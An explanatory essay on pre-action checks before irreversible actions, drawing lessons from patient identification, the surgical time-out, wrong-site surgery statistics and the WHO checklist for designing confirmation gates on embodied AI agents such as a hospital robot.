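# Checks before irreversible actions: what medicine's verification pauses teach about AI agents that act in the physical world

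## What a pre-action check is and when it is worth having

A pre-action check is any test that a person or program applies to a proposed action before it takes effect. For decades, hospital staff have checked that the patient matches the paperwork before operating or giving medicine. Engineers now face the same problem with AI systems that steer vehicles or move robot arms. These systems can carry out an instruction competently on the wrong person or object, and some of the results are irreversible.

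### The patient in bed 4

Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to take an infusion bag to the patient in bed 4, hang it and start the pump. The pharmacy made up the bag for Mrs. Lind, who was in bed 4 that morning. At noon a porter moved her to bed 9, and Mr. Brandt took her place. The robot finds bed 4, hangs the bag without spilling any and starts the pump, so Mr. Brandt gets Mrs. Lind's drug.

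Something very close to this has happened to people. *Moved Too Soon*, a case report on PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, describes how a nurse brought one patient, Mr. J, clonazepam meant for another, Mr. X. Mr. J was due to move down the hall and Mr. X to take over his room, and the hospital's computer showed the change before either man had moved. Mr. J had begun to take the medicine when his daughter, also a nurse, asked for a second look.

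Hospital rules therefore forbid staff to identify a patient by the phrase the robot relied on. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires at least two identifiers for each patient in its *National Performance Goals* (2025) and does not accept room number or physical location as either one. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care explains that room and bed numbers change often and are not unique to a patient. Grissinger analysed 813 wrong-patient medication errors that Pennsylvania facilities reported in the second half of 2011 and found similar room numbers among the most frequent contributing factors.

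The robot in the example is an embodied agent, meaning an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. Researchers also use the term for agents with simulated bodies, and they test most embodied agents in simulation. Some embodied agents run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a VLA as a system that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly generates the robot's control commands. The definition excludes systems in which a model only chooses among ready-made skills such as "grasp" or "place". Those systems are easier to check, because a program can read a call such as "hang this bag on that pole" before it runs, but motor commands don't name the pole.

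The robot's mistake is misgrounding, which means that it linked an instruction to the wrong person, object, place or state of the world. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a simulated operating room. A card, visible only in the first picture of the task, named the forceps that the surgeon wanted to keep, and the robot later had to take away the other pair. Six runs reached that step and three failed it, two of them by taking the forceps named on the card. The simulation did not resend earlier pictures, so a model that had not written down which forceps to keep no longer had that information. Six runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the models were recent (Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.1) and the fact was simple. In another task from the benchmark, a robot responds to infusion alarms at night in intensive care, and it can fail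 by hanging a look-alike bag that has another patient's record number on it.

### How much of the damage can anyone undo?

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect at acceptable cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of AI agents that change course in the middle of a task, uses nearly the same definition, in which either no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. It also distinguishes an agent's memory from the outside world, since a programmer can always restore the memory to an earlier state but often can't do the same for the world.

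The words "acceptable cost" make irreversibility a matter of degree. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the time and energy that undoing would take, and contrasts an opened jar with a smashed one. If the robot on the ward leaves Mrs. Lind's bag on Mr. Brandt's bedside table, a nurse can put it right in a minute. If the bag is hanging on his pole with the pump off, that takes a little longer. Once the pump is running, the nurse can stop it but cannot remove the drug already in his blood.

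Stopping an action as soon as someone notices an error may not prevent lasting harm. In *One Dose, Two Errors*, Filice describes a patient who received another patient's amphotericin, a highly toxic antifungal drug. Staff stopped the drug as soon as they noticed, but the patient still needed dialysis for several more days, and kidney function never returned to its earlier level. Robots can also cause mechanical losses that they can't reverse. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes cases where objects fall off a table and out of the arm's reach.

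Economists have explained why a pause is worth more before an irreversible action than before an ordinary one. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on which tasks suit AI, cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, because better information may still arrive. Reading a wristband for ten seconds provides such information, which loses most of its value once the pump starts. For the bag on the table, delivering first and correcting mistakes later may take less effort than checking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), on AI agents under light supervision, similarly concludes that harder-to-repair actions justify more evidence and independent review beforehand.

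### Five parts of a confirmation gate

A confirmation gate is a pre-action check that holds the action until a person or a program answers. Its designer has to decide what triggers it, what evidence it uses, who or what judges that evidence, what happens if the answer is no, and what happens if no answer comes.

The trigger determines which actions the gate holds for a check. A gate on every movement would stop the robot at each door. A gate triggered only by low confidence would miss the error in Mr. Brandt's case, because the robot was told bed 4 and is standing at bed 4, so it would report high confidence. A trigger tied to the action, such as "any pump start", does not depend on the robot's reported confidence.

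Many gates fail because their evidence is bad. The ward's bed list is useless here if nobody has updated it. It is worse than useless if the robot took its destination from the same list, because the two will then agree and the check will seem to confirm the error. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes the general point that several estimates which share one bad calibration can agree while all are wrong. Mr. J's nurse was misled by an outdated record. The nurse went away to check, then came back and asked, "Aren't you Mr. X?" The computer still listed Mr. X in that room, and the patient himself corrected the mistake. Evidence also goes out of date, so a robot that reads a wristband and then waits twenty minutes in the corridor needs to read the wristband again.

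The judge may be a nurse at the bedside, a remote operator, a second AI model or a few lines of code that compare two record numbers. Code makes the comparison the same way every time, but it will not detect that the patient looks puzzled. A check by a second person or model is independent if they make it without seeing the first checker's answer. If they have already seen "Mrs. Lind, bed 4, confirmed" on the screen, the check is primed, and agreeing is the easiest thing to do.

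If the check fails, the robot needs another course of action. It could return the bag to the pharmacy, look for Mrs. Lind or call the nurse, but trying again with the same bed number would repeat the mistake. The check may also be inconclusive. If Mr. Brandt's wristband is under the blanket, for example, the scanner returns nothing, and a check that stops the robot only for a mismatch would let it proceed. *Physical AI* requires "unknown" to be kept separate from "false". In its worked example, a robot that moves laboratory vials must inspect again or refuse to proceed when it cannot establish a vial's identity.

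The nurse may be too busy to answer the robot. Holding the bag until the nurse replies can harm Mrs. Lind, whose old bag is running empty. The sensible default depends on which patient the delay can hurt and how soon, so the designer should set a time limit and name the next person to call. A reply can also go missing after the action. If the robot sends the start command and the connection drops, the pump may or may not be running, and *Physical AI* warns that repeating a command after a lost acknowledgment can double a dose. The robot has to look at the pump before it sends anything else.

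### Warning, confirmation, verification and forcing function

People use these four words loosely, and the differences decide whether Mr. Brandt gets the wrong drug.

A warning gives information without stopping the action. The robot's screen might show "bed assignments changed today" while the arm is already lifting the bag. A confirmation pauses the action until someone approves it, with a prompt such as "Start infusion for bed 4. Are you sure?" A nurse who is mistaken about who is in bed 4 will press yes, because the answer relies on the same belief that caused the error.

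Verification means a fresh comparison with the facts. The robot scans the band on Mr. Brandt's wrist, reads the record number on the bag and finds that they differ. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* for 2025 divides identification into two aims, which are to establish that this is the person for whom the treatment is intended and then to match the treatment to that person. Scanning only the wristband would confirm that the man in bed 4 is Mr. Brandt but leave the bag unchecked. Some checks fall between confirmation and verification. The Joint Commission's safety bulletin *Quick Safety 45* recommends "active confirmation", such as typing the patient's initials or matching a photograph, which at least requires the clinician to produce or look at a fact about the patient.

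A forcing function makes the next step impossible until the check has been done. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, gives the example of cars that lurched when drivers shifted out of "park", until manufacturers made drivers press the brake pedal first. On the robot, the pump could stay locked until the two record numbers match. Wan and Bolton, engineers at the University at Buffalo, complain that the literature defines forcing functions loosely, so designers struggle to choose one for a given error and to see how much it reduces resilience. On a ward, for example, a pump that needs a wristband also stays locked when someone has cut the wristband off in an emergency.

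The lock doesn't guarantee that the check behind it is a good one. A designer can lock the pump behind an "are you sure?" button as firmly as behind a scan, but the button ensures only that someone presses yes before the pump runs.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Two numbers describe how well a check sorts actions. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions it stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct actions it stops. A check can have a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate even when nearly all the actions it stops are correct.

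Take 100,000 actions of which 10 are wrong, and a check with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It stops 9 of the 10 wrong actions. It also stops 1% of the 99,990 right ones, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,009 stops, 9 are real, or about 1 in 112. In general, if w is the share of actions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of stops that are real is

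wc / (wc + (1 − w)f).

When w is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Small changes to the example show what helps.

| The check | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions stopped | Real stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 90%, false alarm rate 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Catch rate raised to 100% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| False alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 1 in 12 |
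| Original rates, but run only on 5,000 actions that include all 10 wrong ones | 9 | about 50 | 1 in 7 |

Lowering the false alarm rate greatly changes the experience of the person who answers the alarms, while raising the catch rate to 100% barely changes it. A better trigger for the check also makes a large difference, provided it covers the wrong actions.

Frequent false alarms can reduce the number of errors the check prevents. A nurse who presses "continue" at every stop without looking is right 111 times out of 112. If this becomes a habit and the nurse overrides two of every three correct stops, the check still flags 9 wrong actions but prevents only 3, so a check that catches 90% of wrong actions prevents only 30% of them. Hospitals have the same problem with bedside monitors, and the Joint Commission tells them to consider whether particular alarm signals add needlessly to "alarm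 noise and alarm fatigue".

A gate tested on software agents would have caused many needless stops. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied it to recorded runs of AI agents that use software tools. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would also have stopped 1,904 of 8,761 actions, about 22%. The two counts come from different sets of runs, so their ratio isn't meaningful. Nobody had to respond to the stops, so the study doesn't show how long a person would have kept reading them. For robots, *Physical AI* recommends reporting false stops per operating hour alongside missed failures, which expresses the burden in units a ward manager can use.

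The gate is worth having if the errors it prevents would do more harm than its needless stops. In the original example, it prevents 9 errors for every 1,000 needless stops, so, leaving aside the resources needed to run it, the gate is justified if one wrong action is worse than about 111 needless stops. At half a minute each, those stops take just under an hour of somebody's time. Permanent kidney damage is clearly worse than losing that hour, but a pillow on the wrong bed is not. This calculation assumes that whoever reviews the stops looks as carefully at the thousandth as at the first.

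Medicine is a useful comparison because capable people occasionally mistake one patient, body part or procedure for another, and the harm can be permanent. PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019) cites an estimate of one such error in about 112,000 operations. Errors this rare make it hard to prove that any single measure, such as the team's spoken time-out before the first cut, prevents them. The comparison may fail where hospitals depend on help that a robot lacks, such as a daughter who knows which medicines her father takes. It may also fail where fifty robots run the same faulty model and all make the same mistake.

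## The surgical time-out and wrong-site surgery

A surgeon who operates skilfully on the wrong knee has made the same kind of mistake as the robot that hung Mrs. Lind's bag on Mr. Brandt's pole. Hospitals call this a wrong-site error, and most counts also include operations on the wrong patient and wrong procedures. US hospitals try to prevent these errors with a three-step routine called the Universal Protocol. The last step is the time-out, when the team confirms the patient, site and procedure aloud immediately before starting.

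### From "Sign Your Site" to a national rule

Surgeons' associations made the early attempts to prevent wrong-site surgery. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons reviewed ten years of malpractice claims, polled its members and started the "Sign Your Site" campaign to urge surgeons to mark the correct place on the patient's skin. The North American Spine Society went further, because ink on the back doesn't show which vertebra lies underneath. Through its "Sign, Mark and X-ray" programme, it told surgeons to mark the exact level and side with an indicator that shows up on an X-ray. A handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2008) describes both campaigns and cites a survey in which nearly half of the surgeons had changed their routine in response to "Sign Your Site".

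The Joint Commission had meanwhile begun to collect reports of such errors, starting with a 1995 case in Florida in which a surgeon amputated the wrong leg. In 1998 it recommended the three steps that later became the Universal Protocol. Hospitals did not have to follow the advice, and reports kept coming. On 9 May 2003 the Commission held a summit with the American Medical Association and dozens of other professional groups. The Commission approved the protocol that July and made it compulsory for accredited hospitals, clinics and surgical offices from 1 July 2004, as Siddiqui (2007) describes in *Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol*. The protocol covers every invasive procedure, including needle biopsies at the bedside.

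The three steps have hardly changed since. In January 2026 the Joint Commission moved them into a new chapter of its rulebook, the *National Performance Goals*, and Stanton (2025) reports that the new chapter added no requirements.

### Step one: compare the records

Verification starts long before the patient reaches the operating room. Under the original protocol, staff confirmed the patient's identity, the procedure and the site when they scheduled the operation, when the patient arrived, whenever one caregiver handed the patient to another, and before the patient left the preparation area. The Joint Commission now requires a standard list of items that must be at hand, including the signed consent form, the medical history, correctly labelled scans and any implants. Staff involve the patient in these checks when possible.

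This step catches disagreements between records, which are common. At one large academic hospital, 1.38% of surgical bookings (about 1 in 72) contained an error, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Surgical Case Listing Accuracy* (2010). Staff noticed the errors before surgery or in the operating room, and none led to an operation on the wrong site or patient.

The time-out is much less likely to catch an error that every record shares. In *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"*, Stahel, Mehler and colleagues (2009) estimate that 20% to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures stem from errors made before the patient enters hospital. For example, a surgeon may dictate "left" for "right" in a clinic note, or someone may mislabel an X-ray. Staff may then copy the wrong side onto the booking and the consent form.

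*Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a separate source of evidence exposed a scheduling error. A patient needed a new right knee, but someone scheduled the left, and the patient signed a consent form for the left. The hospital was testing a system in which the surgeon records a spoken description of the operation while talking to the patient in the clinic, and staff replay it on the day of surgery. Staff noticed that the recording didn't match the booking, cancelled the operation and later confirmed that the right knee was the correct one. Without the recording, which was made before the booking, staff would have had a signed consent form that supported the error.

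Staff also need a rule for what to do when a check reveals a discrepancy. AHRQ noted in 2008 that published guidelines called for a checklist but didn't include such a rule. Pennsylvania's later recommendations make the person who will operate responsible for resolving every discrepancy before the procedure, and some hospitals cancel the case if the paperwork is incomplete the day before.

### Step two: mark the site

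The surgeon marks the skin while the patient is awake and able to object. During the operation, when the patient is asleep and drapes hide most of the body, the mark shows which site was chosen. It is especially useful for preventing a swap of left and right, because the surgeon can check for ink where the incision will go instead of relying on memory.

Site marks can fail, though. Stahel and colleagues photographed a forearm that three doctors had marked in turn. The intern wrote on the dressing, which came off. The resident used an ordinary pen, which washed off when staff cleaned the skin. Only the senior surgeon's mark, made with a permanent marker, remained. Marks can also be misread. An "X" may mean "cut here" or "not here", and PSNet describes confusion in the United Kingdom over whether a mark showed the area to operate on or the area to avoid. Stahel and colleagues warn surgeons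 with the initials N.O. not to sign with them. Patients make mistakes too when they mark the site themselves. In a study that AHRQ cites, doctors asked patients to write "no" on the foot or ankle that was not due for surgery, and only 60% marked it correctly.

A missing mark is a more serious problem because it could mean either that the surgeon is looking at the wrong leg or that the ink has washed off the correct one. A surgeon who assumes the ink has washed off and carries on has treated an inconclusive check as a pass.

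Surgeons can't always rely on marking the site. Ink doesn't work on teeth or on the lining of the mouth, and on a premature baby it may leave a permanent tattoo. On the spine, a surgeon can mark the correct level on the skin and still fuse the wrong vertebrae after cutting down to the bone. Hospitals use X-rays or diagrams in such cases. Errors seem to be more common at these sites. In *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room*, Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) found that dentistry and neurosurgery had the highest rates of reported operating-room errors in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals, at about 1.5 per 10,000 cases each. Of the 13 neurosurgical errors, 10 were on the spine. This pattern would appear if marks work well elsewhere, but also if teeth and vertebrae are simply easier to confuse than knees.

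It matters who marks the surgical site, because a mark is only as reliable as the thinking behind it. A person who reads "left" on the consent form and marks the left knee has copied the record without checking it. The Joint Commission therefore wants the site marked by the practitioner who is accountable for the procedure and will be present for it, with limited exceptions. A Swiss hospital had trained nurses mark the site instead and reported no wrong-site surgery in nearly three years. Clarke (2017), in *Surgeons, sign your site!*, objected that signing makes the surgeon examine the site and talk with the patient, which a hospital loses if it delegates the signature. The Swiss result can't settle the argument, because at one error in 100,000 operations, a typical hospital would expect none in three years whoever did the marking.

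### Step three: stop and say it aloud

Everyone who will take part in the procedure from the beginning must join the time-out, including the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse and the operating room technician. The circulating nurse, who handles records and supplies outside the sterile area, often leads the check. The team must agree on the patient's identity, the surgical site and the procedure. If a second surgeon takes over for another procedure on the same patient, the team repeats the time-out.

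The time-out can catch errors made after the patient leaves the preparation area, such as porters bringing the wrong patient or a nurse cleaning and draping the wrong leg. It can also reveal that the surgeon and the technician have prepared for different operations. It will not help if everyone in the room has learned the same wrong fact from the same form, and it cannot prevent errors made after the first cut. Hospitals in Utah reported 26 wrong-site surgeries in 2022, and the Utah Department of Health and Human Services lists their explanations. In one case, the patient named the right side, the team completed the time-out and staff prepared the right side, but the spinal procedure should have been on the left. In another, the surgeon had a memory slip at the start of the operation and cut the wrong eye muscle.

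Much depends on whether the team members really consult different evidence. If the surgeon announces "left knee, everyone agree?", the check is primed, and a junior technician has to contradict the most senior person in the room. Minnesota's version of the time-out, which the Utah department describes, is more careful:

- The circulating nurse reads the patient's name, procedure and side from the consent form.
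- The anaesthesia provider reads the name from the anaesthesia record and states the procedure in brief.
- The technician says which procedure the instruments on the table are for and confirms seeing the mark.
- The surgeon speaks last, and gives the name, procedure and site from memory.

According to Minnesota's guidance, people tend to agree with the surgeon. Having the surgeon answer last makes this harder. The check isn't fully independent, because each person hears the earlier answers, and the consent form and the anaesthesia record may draw on the same source. But it's still much better for four people to each look at or recall something different than for all four to agree with a single answer.

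Gloystein and colleagues tested a forcing function for this step. The scalpel blades come in a sealed kit linked to the patient's wristband, and the surgeon doesn't get the blade for the first incision until the team has completed and recorded the time-out. Eleven surgeons used the system in 487 orthopaedic operations. Staff raised 17 alerts, about 3% of cases, and no wrong-site surgery occurred. Most alerts came early, with three from the clinic scheduler and nine from the nurse who checked patients in, while the circulating nurse in the operating room raised four. The system may be useful, but the study had no comparison group, and the authors say that standard precautions could have dealt with the same errors. Three of the five authors own shares in the manufacturer and a fourth is its consultant. The absence of errors in 487 operations is also very weak evidence, because the true rate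 could still be as high as 1 in 160, by the usual rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases.

### How often surgeons operate on the wrong site

Nobody knows how often wrong-site surgery happens, and estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things. The best-known rate comes from Kwaan and colleagues, who examined operations from 1985 to 2004 at hospitals that shared a malpractice insurer in Massachusetts. Their rate excludes spine surgery and cases that never reached the insurer. PSNet's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008) gives it as 1 in 112,994. Hempel and colleagues later reviewed 138 studies of wrong-site surgery, surgical fires and objects left inside patients, published between 2004 and 2014. Their median for wrong-site surgery is about 1 in 100,000, according to PSNet's *Wrong-site surgery, retained surgical items, and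 surgical fires* (2016), or some 500 US cases a year, according to The Hospitalist. The highest estimate they found was more than forty times the median.

According to PSNet's *Wrong-side/wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and wrong-patient adverse events*, Seiden and Barach searched four databases and included procedures outside the operating room, so their total is higher. Neily and colleagues used Veterans Health Administration records, for which two offices compare their lists every quarter to find missing cases. The lowest national count comes from the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), which relies on voluntary reports.

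| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwaan and colleagues | Cases known to a malpractice insurer, without the spine | 1 in 112,994 operations |
| Hempel and colleagues | Median of published estimates | about 1 in 100,000 procedures |
| Neily and colleagues | Errors reported in veterans' operating rooms, 2010–2017, including wrong or expired implants | about 1 in 18,800 procedures |
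| Seiden and Barach | US cases in and outside the operating room | 1,300 to 2,700 a year |
| Utah Department of Health and Human Services | Reports that state rules require, 2022 | 26 in one state |
| Joint Commission | Voluntary national reports, 2024 | 127 in the country |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. In 2022, the year of Utah's 26 cases, the Joint Commission counted 89 nationwide. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so if every state had reported at its rate, the total would have been around 2,600, close to the top of Seiden and Barach's range. One small state in one year is weak evidence, but it suggests that the voluntary count misses most cases. Texas data also suggest an undercount. A Dallas newspaper found at least 200 reported "never events" a year in the state's hospitals, according to Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered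 from potentially deadly surgical mistakes* (2026). These events include wrong-site surgery, objects left inside patients and other errors. The Joint Commission received 246 reports of wrong surgery and forgotten objects nationwide in 2024.

Even the lowest of these rates matters over a career. In a survey that Stahel and colleagues cite, a quarter of 138 neurosurgeons admitted that they had at some point cut into the wrong side of a patient's head.

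### Does the protocol work?

Kwaan and colleagues reviewed known errors to see whether the protocol would have stopped them, and judged that it might have prevented 62%. That was 8 of 13 cases, because they could obtain medical records for only 13 of their 25. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to about 82% through chance alone. In the cases they thought the protocol would miss, the error had entered the documents weeks before surgery.

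Richard Croteau of the Joint Commission reviewed the same cases and concluded that the protocol would have prevented all but one, if staff had followed it as intended. *Study: Why are wrong-site surgeries still occurring?* (2006) reports both views. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as the protocol. Croteau imagined a team that carries out every step thoroughly and traces a doubtful document back to its source. Kwaan and colleagues argued that more steps could make matters worse and that simpler rules would improve compliance. The 28 hospitals whose rules they studied already required an average of 12 redundant checks of the site. The second view is more useful to a designer, because a check that works only when everybody performs it perfectly will fail on a busy day. At the time, Joint Commission inspectors were finding that 15% to 20% of organisations did not perform the time-out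 consistently.

Later studies of errors also point to missed steps. Stahel and colleagues (2010) examined some 27,000 incidents that doctors had reported to a Colorado insurer and found 107 procedures at the wrong site and 25 on the wrong patient. Doctors outside the surgical specialties were responsible for 14 of the 25 wrong-patient procedures, so a routine that surgeons designed for operating rooms had left out many of the people who needed it. Clarke, who works for the insurer, writes that there were still 10 to 15 cases a year after the study was published. Tan and colleagues (2023) studied 68 malpractice claims that an insurer closed between 2013 and 2020, and listed failure to follow a policy or protocol as a contributing factor in 84%. The Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* cites their study as evidence that wrong-site surgery still happens.

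In the Colorado study, nobody had done a time-out in 72% of the wrong-site cases. To judge whether skipping it raised the risk, we would also need to know how often doctors skipped it when nothing went wrong. If they skipped it in 20% of all procedures, an error was about ten times as likely without a time-out, but if they skipped it in 72%, an error was equally likely with or without one. The study doesn't report this rate, and it covers six and a half years that began before the protocol was compulsory, when many doctors would have had no reason to do a time-out. Investigators who know that an operation went wrong are also likely to find fault with the check that preceded it.

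A comparison over time avoids some of these problems. Algie, Mahar and colleagues (2015) looked for such studies in *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery*, a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. They found only two that met their standards. One came from a dental clinic in Taiwan, where instructors showed junior staff past cases of wrong-tooth extraction, explained the guidelines and gave feedback. The clinic performed 24,406 extractions before the training and 28,084 after it, and the yearly number of mishaps fell by between four and five when the training began. This result is encouraging about training, but the clinic was not testing the Universal Protocol.

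The other study did test it, on 22,743 neurosurgical patients at a hospital in Peoria, Illinois. It compared the years before and after the protocol arrived in July 2004 and found significantly fewer wrong-site operations afterwards. Algie and colleagues reanalysed the data as an interrupted time series, estimating the trend before the change and then looking for a departure from it. The rate had already been falling steeply and was approaching zero, so the simple before-and-after comparison had attributed an earlier improvement to the protocol. They estimated a drop of 0.078 percentage points when the protocol arrived, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.176 to a rise of 0.02, so it could have been chance. The slope did change significantly, but upwards, because a rate that has nearly reached zero cannot keep falling at the same speed.

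The most favourable numbers come from Neily and colleagues. Among nearly 6.6 million operations in veterans' hospitals, the rate of the most serious reported errors fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 between 2000 and 2017. Reports of close calls showed no clear trend, which makes it less likely that staff had stopped reporting. This is the best sign that determined effort by a hospital system can make these errors rarer. But the data can't isolate the effect of the time-out, because the same hospitals were also investigating each serious case, sharing the lessons every quarter and rewriting their rules for spine and eye surgery. Each hospital also graded the severity of its own errors.

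### Why the effect is so hard to prove

Wrong-site surgery is so rare that a trial of the time-out would need millions of operations. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the time-out halves it. A trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level) would need about 4.7 million operations in each group, and would expect roughly 47 errors in one group and 24 in the other. The veterans' hospitals performed 3.2 million operations in eight years. Hospitals would also have to agree to skip the time-out in half of their operations, and few ethics committees would allow that.

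Researchers count reported errors, and that count depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them staff report. A new safety rule may change both. For example, staff at a group of hospitals might report 10% of 100 errors a year. After the hospitals introduce a time-out, errors might fall to 50, while the newly trained staff report 30% of them. Reports would then rise from 10 to 15 even though half as many patients were injured.

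From 2010, a new system in the veterans' hospitals clearly required staff to report certain errors they might once have ignored, such as implanting an artificial lens after its expiry date. The overall rate of reported errors in the operating room then rose from 0.4 to 0.53 per 10,000, even though the rate of the most serious ones was falling over the longer period. Expired lenses made up 52 of the 277 errors. A reader who saw only the overall rate would conclude that surgery had become more dangerous.

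The Joint Commission warns against inferring trends from its own counts of wrong surgeries, which were 94 in 2020, 118 in 2021, 89 in 2022, 112 in 2023 and 127 in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Joint Commission moves in January* reports that the Commission will adopt the National Quality Forum's list of serious events from 1 January 2027. Jacobs (2026) describes this as a meaningful shift in how hospitals define and review serious events. Any jump in the count that year could come from the new definitions alone.

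Close calls are more practical to measure because they are hundreds or thousands of times as common as completed errors. A hospital that finds mistakes in 1% of its bookings can learn within months whether a new check finds more of them. But counting them reveals little about the rare error that gets past every check, and the count includes trivial mistakes. Of the 17 alerts in the scalpel study, six concerned patient details such as a wrong date of birth, and some of those patients would surely have had the correct operation anyway.

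### Wrong-side nerve blocks and the moment of the pause

Before a knee operation, an anaesthetist may numb the leg by injecting local anaesthetic beside a nerve. This nerve block usually happens before the surgical team's time-out. If the anaesthetist injects the wrong leg, the time-out can still prevent surgery on that leg, but it comes too late to prevent the injection.

Nerve blocks and pain injections accounted for a third of the 48 wrong-side procedures that hospitals reported to the Joint Commission for 2024. In the veterans' hospitals, 27 of the 28 anaesthesiology errors were on the wrong side. Hospitals in an earlier Joint Commission project found that their time-outs for blocks were inconsistent or absent. Pennsylvania now recommends a separate time-out for the block, led by the person who gives it.

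British anaesthetists had introduced such a pause with a campaign called Stop Before You Block. The anaesthetist and an assistant were to stop before inserting the needle, look at the surgeon's mark and confirm the side. Wrong-side blocks continued. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which then investigated patient-safety incidents in England, and others found that staff were pausing too early or skipping the pause.

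An early pause can fail to prevent a mistake. Suppose the two of them check the consent form and the mark as soon as the patient is on the trolley. The anaesthetist then draws up the drug, helps to turn the patient, moves the ultrasound machine to the other side of the trolley and answers a question from a colleague. A blanket now covers the mark. When the anaesthetist picks up the needle, the nearer leg is the wrong one. Both people correctly remember doing the check, which may even make them less likely to look again.

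The later method is called Prep, Stop, Block. The team finishes all the preparation, stops to check the side, and then inserts the needle immediately. The check itself is nearly the same as before, but nobody now has time to turn the patient or walk round the trolley between the check and the injection. Wrong-side blocks are rare, so it is hard to prove whether the method has reduced them. But the reasoning is sound, because a check can only catch mistakes that people have already made, and any delay between the check and the action gives them time to make another.

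American cases show the same weakness. One Utah hospital traced a wrong-site operation in 2022 partly to a delay between the end of the time-out and the start of surgery. Under Minnesota's guidance, the time-out takes place only after the surgeon has scrubbed and put on a gown, because an earlier one leaves room for "memory interference". Siddiqui describes a rule that depends on whether the pathologist leaves the patient, not on how much time passes. A pathologist who leaves after checking the patient's identity must check it again on returning, but one who stays continuously from the decision to do the procedure until the needle goes in does not have to mark the site.

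A later pause has drawbacks. The patient is often the best source of information but may be unconscious by the time the surgeon is ready to cut, so Stahel and colleagues would ideally hold the time-out while the patient is awake. Some hospitals therefore do it twice, once with the patient and again just before the incision. Errors found late are also harder to fix. If a nurse finds a wrong booking two days ahead, someone can call the surgeon's office, but if the circulating nurse finds it after the patient is anaesthetised, the team has to search for the original scan under pressure to carry on. Early checks are for faults that take time to fix, and a final check is still needed.

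The final check belongs just before each irreversible act, and an operation may contain several. At the time-out before the first cut, a spine surgeon can't yet confirm which vertebra the instruments will reach, so the veterans' hospitals require an X-ray with a marker in place once the operation is under way. For eye surgery, they planned to have staff read back the lens's expiry date at the time-out and again just before the surgeon implants it. The robot on the ward would need to pause after hanging the bag and before starting the pump, because it could still turn to the wrong bed after a scan at the door.

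## The WHO surgical checklist and how a check becomes a ritual

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical checklist that makes the time-out part of a longer routine. Researchers have since compared death rates before and after hospitals adopted it, and cameras in operating rooms have recorded how teams carry it out. The recordings are relevant to any confirmation gate because they show how a check can become a ritual that staff perform or record as done without anyone checking the facts.

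### Three pauses and nineteen items

The team goes through the checklist aloud at three moments. At the sign-in, before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the site, the procedure and their consent, and that the site is marked. They also ask about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. At the time-out, everyone gives their name and role, and then the team confirms the patient, site and procedure as usual. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the others raise concerns, and someone confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse names the procedure, confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and checks the label on any specimen.

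Most of these items have little to do with identity. Many are reminders, and because people often forget antibiotics, a reminder about them often helps. Asking which knee to operate on helps only when the team has the wrong knee, perhaps once in 100,000 operations. So if fewer patients die after a hospital adopts the list, the reminders may account for the entire drop.

### Two studies that found large benefits

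*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, including hospitals in Seattle and London and a rural district hospital in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

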